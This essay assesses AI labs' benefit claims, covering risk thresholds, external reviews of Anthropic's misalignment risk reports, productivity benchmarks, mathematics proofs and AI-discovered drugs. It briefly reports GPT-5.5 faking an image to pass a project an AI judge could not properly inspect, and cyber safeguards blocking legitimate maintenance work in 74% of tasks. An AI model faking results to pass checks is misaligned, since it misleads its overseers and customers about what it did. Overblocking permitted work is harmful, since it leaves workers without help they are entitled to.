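Mowshowitz responded to Anthropic's August conclusion with "They would think that. Obviously they cannot be objective about this." He sees some merit in several of the claimed benefits and sees both sides of the argument, but thinks the company has done far less than people had hoped. The same objection applies to any developer that judges its own models. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, but outsiders can learn little from a favourable determination unless they can check the reasoning.

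METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has checked parts of the risk assessments. Anthropic's February risk rating for automated research was the lowest of the four. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this rating, because it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of the report and the answers to more than two dozen questions.

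In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August report's conclusion that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

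Anthropic expects the benefits to come from greater capability. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are weak, it will rise with the same improvements that are supposed to cure diseases. The August 2026 determination would then be weak evidence about the next model's risk.

The October review covers only misalignment, so it doesn't assess Anthropic's benefits. It was also fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

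Outsiders may soon look at more of the report, though not necessarily at the benefits. Anthropic must commission a full external review when a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important safety information. In August, Anthropic didn't think it had reached that threshold. AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, after seeing internal data, METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, a conclusion it based mainly on what it expected from future models.

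The trust can also request an external review at any time, a power Anthropic gave it in April. It did not request one for the August report, but Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

Even a full external review might not assess the benefits. Reviewers report on whether there is enough information to assess the risks, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree with key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. A reviewer could dispute the risk-benefit determination as a key claim. But Anthropic selects reviewers for their expertise in dangerous capabilities, and someone who can tell when a model is hiding its abilities may not know how to value a faster drug trial. The policy also provides for a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right.

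AI companies rarely say in their safety frameworks how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on risk or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. Without such a limit, a reader can't tell whether a company found the risk acceptable because it was small or because the expected benefits were large.

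### Should some risks be off limits whatever the benefits?

The promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was closer to a fixed limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required safeguards to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company never quantified "acceptable", but benefits were not supposed to justify an exception.

One argument for such a limit is that weighing benefits against risks can justify almost any risk if the promised benefit is large enough. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. A company that claims a 1% chance of bringing a cure forward by one year can count 100,000 expected lives saved. On a simple count of lives, that would justify a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million people. No one can check the 1%, and the company that supplies it profits from the release.

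A limit also protects people who never agreed to the risk. Shareholders and customers choose to deal with a lab, but someone who dies in a pandemic may never have used its products. If the harm is irreversible, the winners can't compensate the losers afterwards, so a common defense of policies that make some people worse off doesn't apply.

Regulators in other fields have both set limits on risk and weighed risks against benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is intolerable, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below about 1 in a million, it considered the risk broadly acceptable. In between, the benefits of an activity can justify its risk, but the company has to keep reducing that risk until the cost of further reductions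 would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

The reply is that someone still has to choose the limit, and a sensible choice depends partly on what people would lose because of it. A limit of zero risk would rule out every useful model and most of modern industry. A limit that is too strict also leads to deaths, though the victims are harder to identify because they are the patients whom a delayed medicine would have saved. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise on the grounds that a limit on one developer doesn't limit the total risk when others carry on.

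A more practical difficulty is that AI risk is hard to measure. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

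They have reason for caution, because the estimated danger of novel biological weapons spans a 400-fold range. With estimates that uncertain, a company could meet or break a numerical risk limit by choosing which end of the range to use. It could do the same when comparing benefits with risks, and would have a second uncertain number to adjust. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to prefer a capability threshold to a numerical risk limit, but not a reason to prefer open-ended weighing to either.

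Capability thresholds are easier to apply, but companies can move them. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for novel weapons once. It explained each change and said the new wording better reflected the danger it was worried about. Mowshowitz expects that if any frontier lab's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a release is pending.

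A framework can include both a limit on risk and a benefit test. The limit would rule out the worst risks without requiring anyone to forecast benefits such as a cure for cancer, and the test would stop a company from imposing smaller risks for no good reason. Meta's framework has roughly this structure, but no published standard for the benefits. Anthropic's has a written benefit test, but no limit on the risk that benefits could justify.

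## Are the productivity claims specified and measured?

A benefit test like Anthropic's needs figures, and the labs have tried to measure one benefit, productivity, meaning output per hour of work. If AI raises productivity, people can have more goods and services, or the same amount for less work.

The labs' productivity claims range from slogans to forecasts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, describes the model as "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes the narrower claim that the best models of the time were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimates that Claude cuts task time by about 80%, and that models of that generation could add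 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade.

Anthropic's claim is far more precise than anything in the charters. It specifies an outcome, the size of the gain, a country, a period and a comparison with work done without AI, and Anthropic explains its method. But Anthropic attributes the gain to AI in general rather than to any particular capability.

For a claim like this to be true, four things have to happen. A model has to be able to do the task. Workers who use it have to finish faster, even counting the time they spend giving instructions and checking the result. Their firms have to turn the saved time into more output or lower prices. People have to end up better off. Most studies test only one of these steps.

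### Can the models do the work?

GDPval tests whether models can do tasks from real jobs. OpenAI chose 44 occupations in which people work mostly on computers, from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people and decided which was better.

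*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of the same step. It contains 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed most of them for clients. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

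| Date | Best GDPval score (wins and ties against experts) | Best Remote Labor Index score (projects completed acceptably) |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro | 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 | |
| July 2026 | | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 |

The February scores come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), the April score from *LLM Benchmark Watch*, and the July score from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest score, about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

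Some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores comes from better testing conditions. The first models had one hour per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. But the testers had already made some of these improvements when the best score was still 4%, so better models probably explain most of the increase since then.

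Both tests leave out some of the hardest parts of a job. The tasks come with complete instructions, and the model never has to ask a client what they want. When OpenAI cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that models with very high scores would lead people to spend more time delegating and checking work, but that even those scores would not show that AI can replace whole jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

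The best AI models of 2026 can do about an eighth, two fifths or more than four fifths of "valuable" work, depending on who chose the tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that picking tasks by their share of GDP is a mistake, because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields. They test models on chip design, trading, cybersecurity and similar work, leaving out government, real estate and insurance, and the best model scores 12%.

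### Do workers finish faster?

A model can do many tasks well and still save little time, because someone has to check its work and redo the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much this matters. If an expert tries the model once and does the task personally when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time the expert spends reviewing its work, *H* is the time the expert would need without AI, and *w* is how often the model's work beats a human's.

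Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task (*H*) and 109 minutes to review the model's output (*R*). GPT-5 took less than five minutes, which is 90 times faster than the expert if you count only the model's time. But its output won only 39% of the comparisons, so the expert would have to review everything and redo 61% of the tasks. That would take an average of 360 minutes per task, only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

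By the same formula, even a model that won every comparison would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster unless reviewing also got quicker. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of using a model, since firms review human work too and people can often repair a bad draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, which experts judged to be about 3% of GPT-5's failures.

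OpenAI calculated these savings without watching anyone use a model at work. METR, which also reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, measured how AI affected developers' work in an early 2025 experiment. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, had them list 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

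That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

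METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

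Results from other kinds of work vary widely. Anthropic lists earlier randomised trials with time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some in which AI slowed people down. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and less experienced agents gained the most. This is better evidence of a benefit than a faster time on a benchmark, because it measures finished work in a real firm.

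The labs' product announcements often compare a new model with an older one. OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra needed half as long as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps a customer choose between the two models, but it doesn't show how much time an accountant would save compared with working without AI.

### From faster tasks to a richer economy

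Anthropic's estimate of economic growth starts from 100,000 conversations with Claude. For each one, Claude estimated how long the work would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. It estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI reduced the time needed by about 80%.

To scale this up, Anthropic used Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. Under the theorem, the gain to the whole economy from improving one activity is roughly the size of the improvement multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. Anthropic measured each improvement as the natural logarithm of the ratio of time without AI to time with it, and weighted it by the task's share of US wages. If a task accounts for 10% of wages and AI halves the time it takes, labour productivity rises by about 7% (0.10 × 0.69, the natural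 logarithm of 2).

The figure of 1.8 percentage points a year comes from adding up the gains across tasks and spreading the total over ten years. The economy would gain roughly as much if AI cut the time spent on 11% of all paid work by 80% and left the rest unchanged. An extra 1.8 points a year would double the recent growth rate.

Anthropic calls this estimate an exercise, not a prediction. The estimate assumes that everyone will adopt AI for these tasks within ten years and that models won't improve in that time. The second assumption makes it too low, as does counting no gain for tasks outside the sample.

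The main omission, however, could make the estimated savings too high. Claude has no access to what people do after a conversation ends, so its estimates leave out any further checking or correction. In GDPval, reviewing a task took about 27% as long as doing it. If Claude's users spent the same proportion of time on checking afterwards, the average task would take about 42 minutes instead of 18. The time saving would fall from 80% to 53%, and the gain to the economy would fall from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 0.85.

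Anthropic has since lowered its own estimate because Claude sometimes fails at tasks. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that, among requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks under an hour and 45% of those over five hours. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* puts the estimate at about 1.0 point a year after allowing for these failures.

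The economist Daron Acemoglu got a much smaller number from the same theorem. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a rise of 0.66% over the whole decade in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Anthropic's original estimate on the same measure was about 1.1% a year, so its total for the decade is more than fifteen times as large. The two estimates differ on how much work AI will change and how much it will save on each task. Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on experiments with older models, so his figure is probably too low for the models of 2026, but nobody has measured the inputs well enough to say by how much.

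Firms can also fail to turn faster tasks into more output. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of developing software. If coding takes 30% of the time and AI halves it, the whole project takes 15% less time. The rest of the work, such as agreeing on what to build and reviewing the code, limits how fast the firm can finish. Anthropic mentions similar bottlenecks in other jobs. AI may help a home inspector write reports, but the inspector still has to travel to the house.

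In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official employment records. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

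A saving of 3% is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because the 3% is measured across all of a person's working hours and the 80% only across the tasks they brought to Claude. Someone who used AI for 4% of their work and saved 80% of that time would save about 3% overall. The Danish data also predate AI agents that could finish long tasks alone, so they are weak evidence of how much time people save in 2026. They are better evidence that workers' pay doesn't automatically rise when AI saves them time.

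Whether people end up better off also depends on who gains and who loses. Suppose a client pays $150 for an AI system to do a project that a freelancer would have done for $633. The client saves $483, but the freelancer loses $633 of income. Society gains if the freelancer spends the 29 hours the project would have taken on something else that people value, but may gain very little if they can't find other work. The Remote Labor Index measures how much AI lowers the cost of its projects, but doesn't track what happens to the freelancers.

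### How far to trust the labs' own figures

The labs have data that nobody else has, which let Anthropic compare time savings across hundreds of occupations using 100,000 Claude conversations. The labs have also published unfavorable results. OpenAI reported that a competitor's model came first on GDPval, and that GPT-5's 90-fold speed advantage almost disappeared after including the time spent reviewing and redoing work. Anthropic's report listed trials that found much smaller time savings than it did.

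Still, honestly published data can give a biased answer. People bring Claude tasks they expect it to be good at, so the savings on those tasks are probably larger than on other similar work. Claude also estimates the savings itself. Anthropic checked its time estimates against 1,000 real software tasks and found a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This shows that Claude can roughly tell long tasks from short ones, but not that its estimates are right on average, because estimates that were always double the actual time would still correlate perfectly with it. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate how long the tasks took. If an average task takes 60 minutes without AI instead of 90, the saving falls from 80% to 70%.

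Independent researchers don't have the conflict of interest, but they still face the other problems. METR's second trial missed the developers who relied on AI most, while Anthropic's sample contains only people who chose to use Claude. METR's result is probably too low and Anthropic's too high, so the true saving for a typical user may lie between them.

AI judges are another source of error. The Center for AI Safety built one to grade projects on the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it to match human evaluators on older models. On two newer models, its scores were two to three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the AI judge couldn't reliably operate the software. A lab that relied on such a judge could report a large gain that its customers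 wouldn't get.

### Which capability produces the gain?

Even a perfect measurement of AI's effect on productivity wouldn't justify building a particular dangerous capability. The studies of tasks, workers and the economy all measure the effects of whole models, or of AI in general.

Programming comes closest to an exception, because software developers account for 19% of Anthropic's estimated gain, more than any other occupation, and programming skill is closely tied to finding software flaws and automating AI research. But the figure covers all the programming people do with Claude, most of which doesn't involve writing exploits.

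OpenAI makes a more specific claim about GPT-5.6. It argues that broad access to the model's cybersecurity skills will make people safer, because OpenAI's tests suggest the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. This claim names the risky capability, but the benefit is fewer successful attacks, not higher productivity.

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is for approved organisations. Fable 5.2, with those safeguards, scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This is some indirect evidence that freelance design and animation don't require giving every user help with hacking or pathogens.

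Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) measured how much the safeguards lowered the model's scores. When they blocked a request, an older Claude model answered instead. Counting all of those tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on Vals AI's general index only from 67.9% to 66.9%, and its score on legal research from 55.3% to 54.3%. The effect was much larger on a test of keeping computer systems running, where the safeguards blocked requests in 74% of tasks and the score fell from 22.9% to 10.7%. Legitimate maintenance can look a lot like an attack, so restricting cyber skills makes the model less useful to some workers.

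These results support restricted release for most office work, since the safeguards remove very little of the benefit. They don't show that Anthropic could have left the dangerous skills out of the model, because Fable may be good at ordinary work partly because of the same training that made Mythos good at hacking. A lab could test this by training two otherwise similar models, one without the dangerous material, and comparing how much time each saves people in ordinary jobs. Moonshot has already done something close to the training step with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

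## Are the science and medicine claims specified and measured?

When labs defend taking serious risks, they usually promise faster science and, above all, cures for disease. AI has already greatly sped up parts of mathematics. The strongest medical results so far come from a few drugs in human trials, which their developers designed mostly with specialised software rather than the general-purpose models that labs call dangerous.

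### The compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed version of the promise. His five-to-ten-year timeline starts only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means millions of copies of a Nobel-level model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing and cheap genome sequencing, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Researchers make about one of these a year, and he thinks they could have made many of them sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, it would make in five to ten years what would take 50 to 100 years at the current rate.

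Amodei accepts that intelligence runs into limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, useful data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year.

Whether it could do so in ten years depends on whether the slow parts of research hold up the fast parts. Suppose half of progress speeds up tenfold and the other half doesn't speed up at all. If the two halves proceed independently, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years' worth. But if each advance has to wait for the one before it, and half of that wait is for experiments that nobody can speed up, then a tenfold speedup of the rest makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years bring 18 years' worth. Amodei thinks most of the big discoveries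 don't depend on one another, which would put biology closer to the first case.

Amodei also predicts some outcomes that people could check, though he says he didn't use a rigorous method to make the list. Cancer is probably the best test. He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and that a reduction of 95% or more seems possible. To fall by 95% in ten years, the death rate would have to drop by 26% a year. If it is still falling by only 2% or 3% a year five years after powerful AI arrives, his forecast will look badly wrong.

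The forecast's ten years start when powerful AI arrives, and people can disagree about when that happens. Amodei thought it could be as early as 2026. By the end of that year, Claude had helped to prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. A supporter of the forecast can always say that the ten years haven't started. Amodei could fix this by naming the date when he thinks they started.

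His rivals have been less specific. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so, but he gave nothing to measure before then. Altman wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer. He gave no date for the cure, and treating patients with it would take further work after AI had worked it out.

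### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, which Aaronson (2026) described in *The Mathocalypse*. That conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems.

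In mathematics, the labs' claims about faster science have come true. The outcome is definite, the evidence is about as good as evidence gets, and the comparison is with 167 years of failed attempts to find a proof. Both results came from frontier labs' AI, so they are good evidence for the value of developing those systems further.

The benefit to people outside mathematics is less clear. Mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are now secure. But anyone who wanted to use them could already have acted as if the hypothesis were true. The proofs matter more as a sign of what the models might do in other fields.

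### Laboratory biology and protein structures

In December 2025, OpenAI reported a laboratory experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, that tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard cloning procedure. In cloning, researchers insert a piece of DNA into bacteria so that the bacteria copy it. GPT-5 proposed changes to the procedure, people in the laboratory tried them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. The best version produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard one from the same amount of DNA.

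That is a large effect on a narrow outcome. A researcher who needs only one correct clone gains little from 79, and still has to wait overnight for the bacteria to grow. The improvement is more useful to a researcher who needs thousands of variants at once.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported a second study, in which GPT-5 designed experiments to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. The automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the cost of making one test protein fell by 40% from the previous best. A lower cost is closer to something other scientists would notice, although OpenAI would have to show that the recipe works for proteins those scientists want.

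Neither study measured how much sooner a laboratory reached a discovery. The best evidence of that kind comes from an older, more specialised system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies how to support innovation, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Clinical articles were also about twice as likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold as other structural biology.

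Some of this difference may exist because productive laboratories tend to adopt new tools like AlphaFold early. Even so, the Innovation Growth Lab looked at what scientists went on to produce, whereas Anthropic's February Risk Report could only count how many had opened the company's tools. New structures and citations are still several steps away from a treatment.

### Drugs in human trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 tests whether it works in hundreds or thousands of people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last updated in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

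Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is the best-documented drug candidate for which AI found both the target in the body and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main outcome was safety. Across the three dose groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

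Xu and colleagues also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on the placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of the field, notes that the gain exceeds the roughly 80 ml that makes a noticeable difference to patients.

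This is promising but weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml, so the true average could be far below 80 ml. The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml, plus or minus roughly 125 ml, so it could be zero. The result is also the best among three doses, and the best of several small groups often looks good by luck.

A larger, phase 3 trial should settle the question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient. Researchers will give patients the drug for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines, according to Respiratory Therapy.

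Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is much further along. In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for the rival drug deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The trial measured an outcome patients care about and compared the drug with an existing treatment, which is very close to measuring its counterfactual benefit. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

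It is less clear how much of that benefit is due to AI. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. AIAIAI.FYI notes that people dispute whether the drug counts as AI-discovered, and that there is no agreed standard for the label. Any count of AI-discovered drugs therefore depends on the definition used.

Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics's drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). The drug company Schrödinger stopped a trial in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

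Pass rates give a broader picture than individual drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) put the phase 1 success rate of AI-discovered molecules at 80–90%, well above the historical average. ProMarket adds that the analysis covered about two dozen molecules and that their success rate fell to around 40% in phase 2, a rate it considers ordinary. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* treats the same 40% as an improvement over an industry average of 29%, citing the data company PitchBook.

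There isn't enough data to tell who is right. PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by companies built around AI. If four out of ten drugs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

The pattern makes sense, though. A molecule can fail phase 1 because it is toxic or the body handles it badly, and AI is good at designing molecules that avoid those problems. A well-designed molecule can still fail phase 2 because blocking its target doesn't help against the disease. Predicting that requires understanding the disease, which is much harder.

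Better phase 1 results alone would not change much. According to rough FDA figures quoted by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3. At those rates, about six of every 100 drugs that start trials get through all three phases. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 85% and changed nothing else, about eight would. That gain of about a fifth would be welcome, but it is far from a tenfold speedup.

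### Why patients wait longer than mathematicians

So far AI has mainly shortened the early stages of drug development. A computer can check a mathematical proof in hours or days, and once the proof is correct the work is done. But a drug designer with an equally good idea still needs to make the molecule, test it in cells and animals, run three phases of trials, get approval, build manufacturing capacity and persuade someone to pay.

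Rentosertib shows how much time this can save. Insilico took about 18 months to go from finding its target to choosing a molecule for preclinical testing (described in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*). This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0*. But developing a drug can take up to 15 years, and saving 1.5 to 3.5 years shortens a 15-year process by only 10–23%. Insilico wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that "none of these advances matter if the drugs can't prove themselves" in trials.

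Amodei has a good reply, which is that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. They approved the mRNA Covid vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks even that was too slow. AI might produce better models of human biology, so that fewer drugs fail in people after succeeding in mice. It could also help recruit patients and write regulatory documents.

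These savings are plausible, but weak drugs are not the only reason trials take time. However well a drug works, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Diseases that progress slowly also need long trials. Amodei allows about one year from start to finish for an effective drug, and the phase 3 treatment period for rentosertib would take that whole year. The Covid vaccines are an unusually favourable case, because so many people were catching the virus that differences between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups appeared within months. Governments had also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

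Amodei is more optimistic about access because people generally use effective medicines once they exist. That is true in rich countries, but tuberculosis has been curable for decades and still kills more than a million people a year. Amodei acknowledges that poverty and inequality affect whether infectious diseases can be eradicated everywhere. A claim about curing disease should therefore specify whether a cure will exist or most patients will receive it.

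Today's trials are an unfair test of the labs, because drugs now reaching phase 3 began years ago, with much weaker AI. A molecule designed by a 2026 model could not have finished testing yet, however well it worked. So the lack of cures is only weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, and success rates in phase 2 over the next few years will be more informative.

### An audit of climate claims

Outsiders can check whether a benefit claim has any support without waiting for results. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), by an energy analyst, does this for the claim that AI will help cut greenhouse gas emissions.

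Joshi identified 154 claims in eight prominent sources, including Google's and Microsoft's sustainability reports and two chapters from the International Energy Agency (IEA). He recorded what evidence each source cited and what type of AI each claim was about.

| Evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic papers | 26% |
| Corporate publications | 29% |
| Media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
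| None | 36% |

Google had said that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the Boston Consulting Group, which had based it on its experience with clients. Google also credited a tool that maps sunlight on roofs with helping partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. According to the footnotes, this figure included all the emissions the solar panels had avoided. Google didn't estimate the tool's own contribution, which is the emissions avoided by panels that people wouldn't have installed without it.

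Of the 154 claims, 150 were about what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as systems that forecast wind or analyse satellite images. Only four were about consumer chatbots and similar tools, although he cites projections in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. He accuses the companies of using the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the energy use of generative AI.

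The audit has limits. Joshi wrote it for the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, and half of his sources came from Microsoft. He also counted language models with a narrow use, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional AI, which makes the split look clearer than it is. And a claim can be false with a citation or true without one. But he published the full list of claims, so anyone who disagrees with his coding can redo it.

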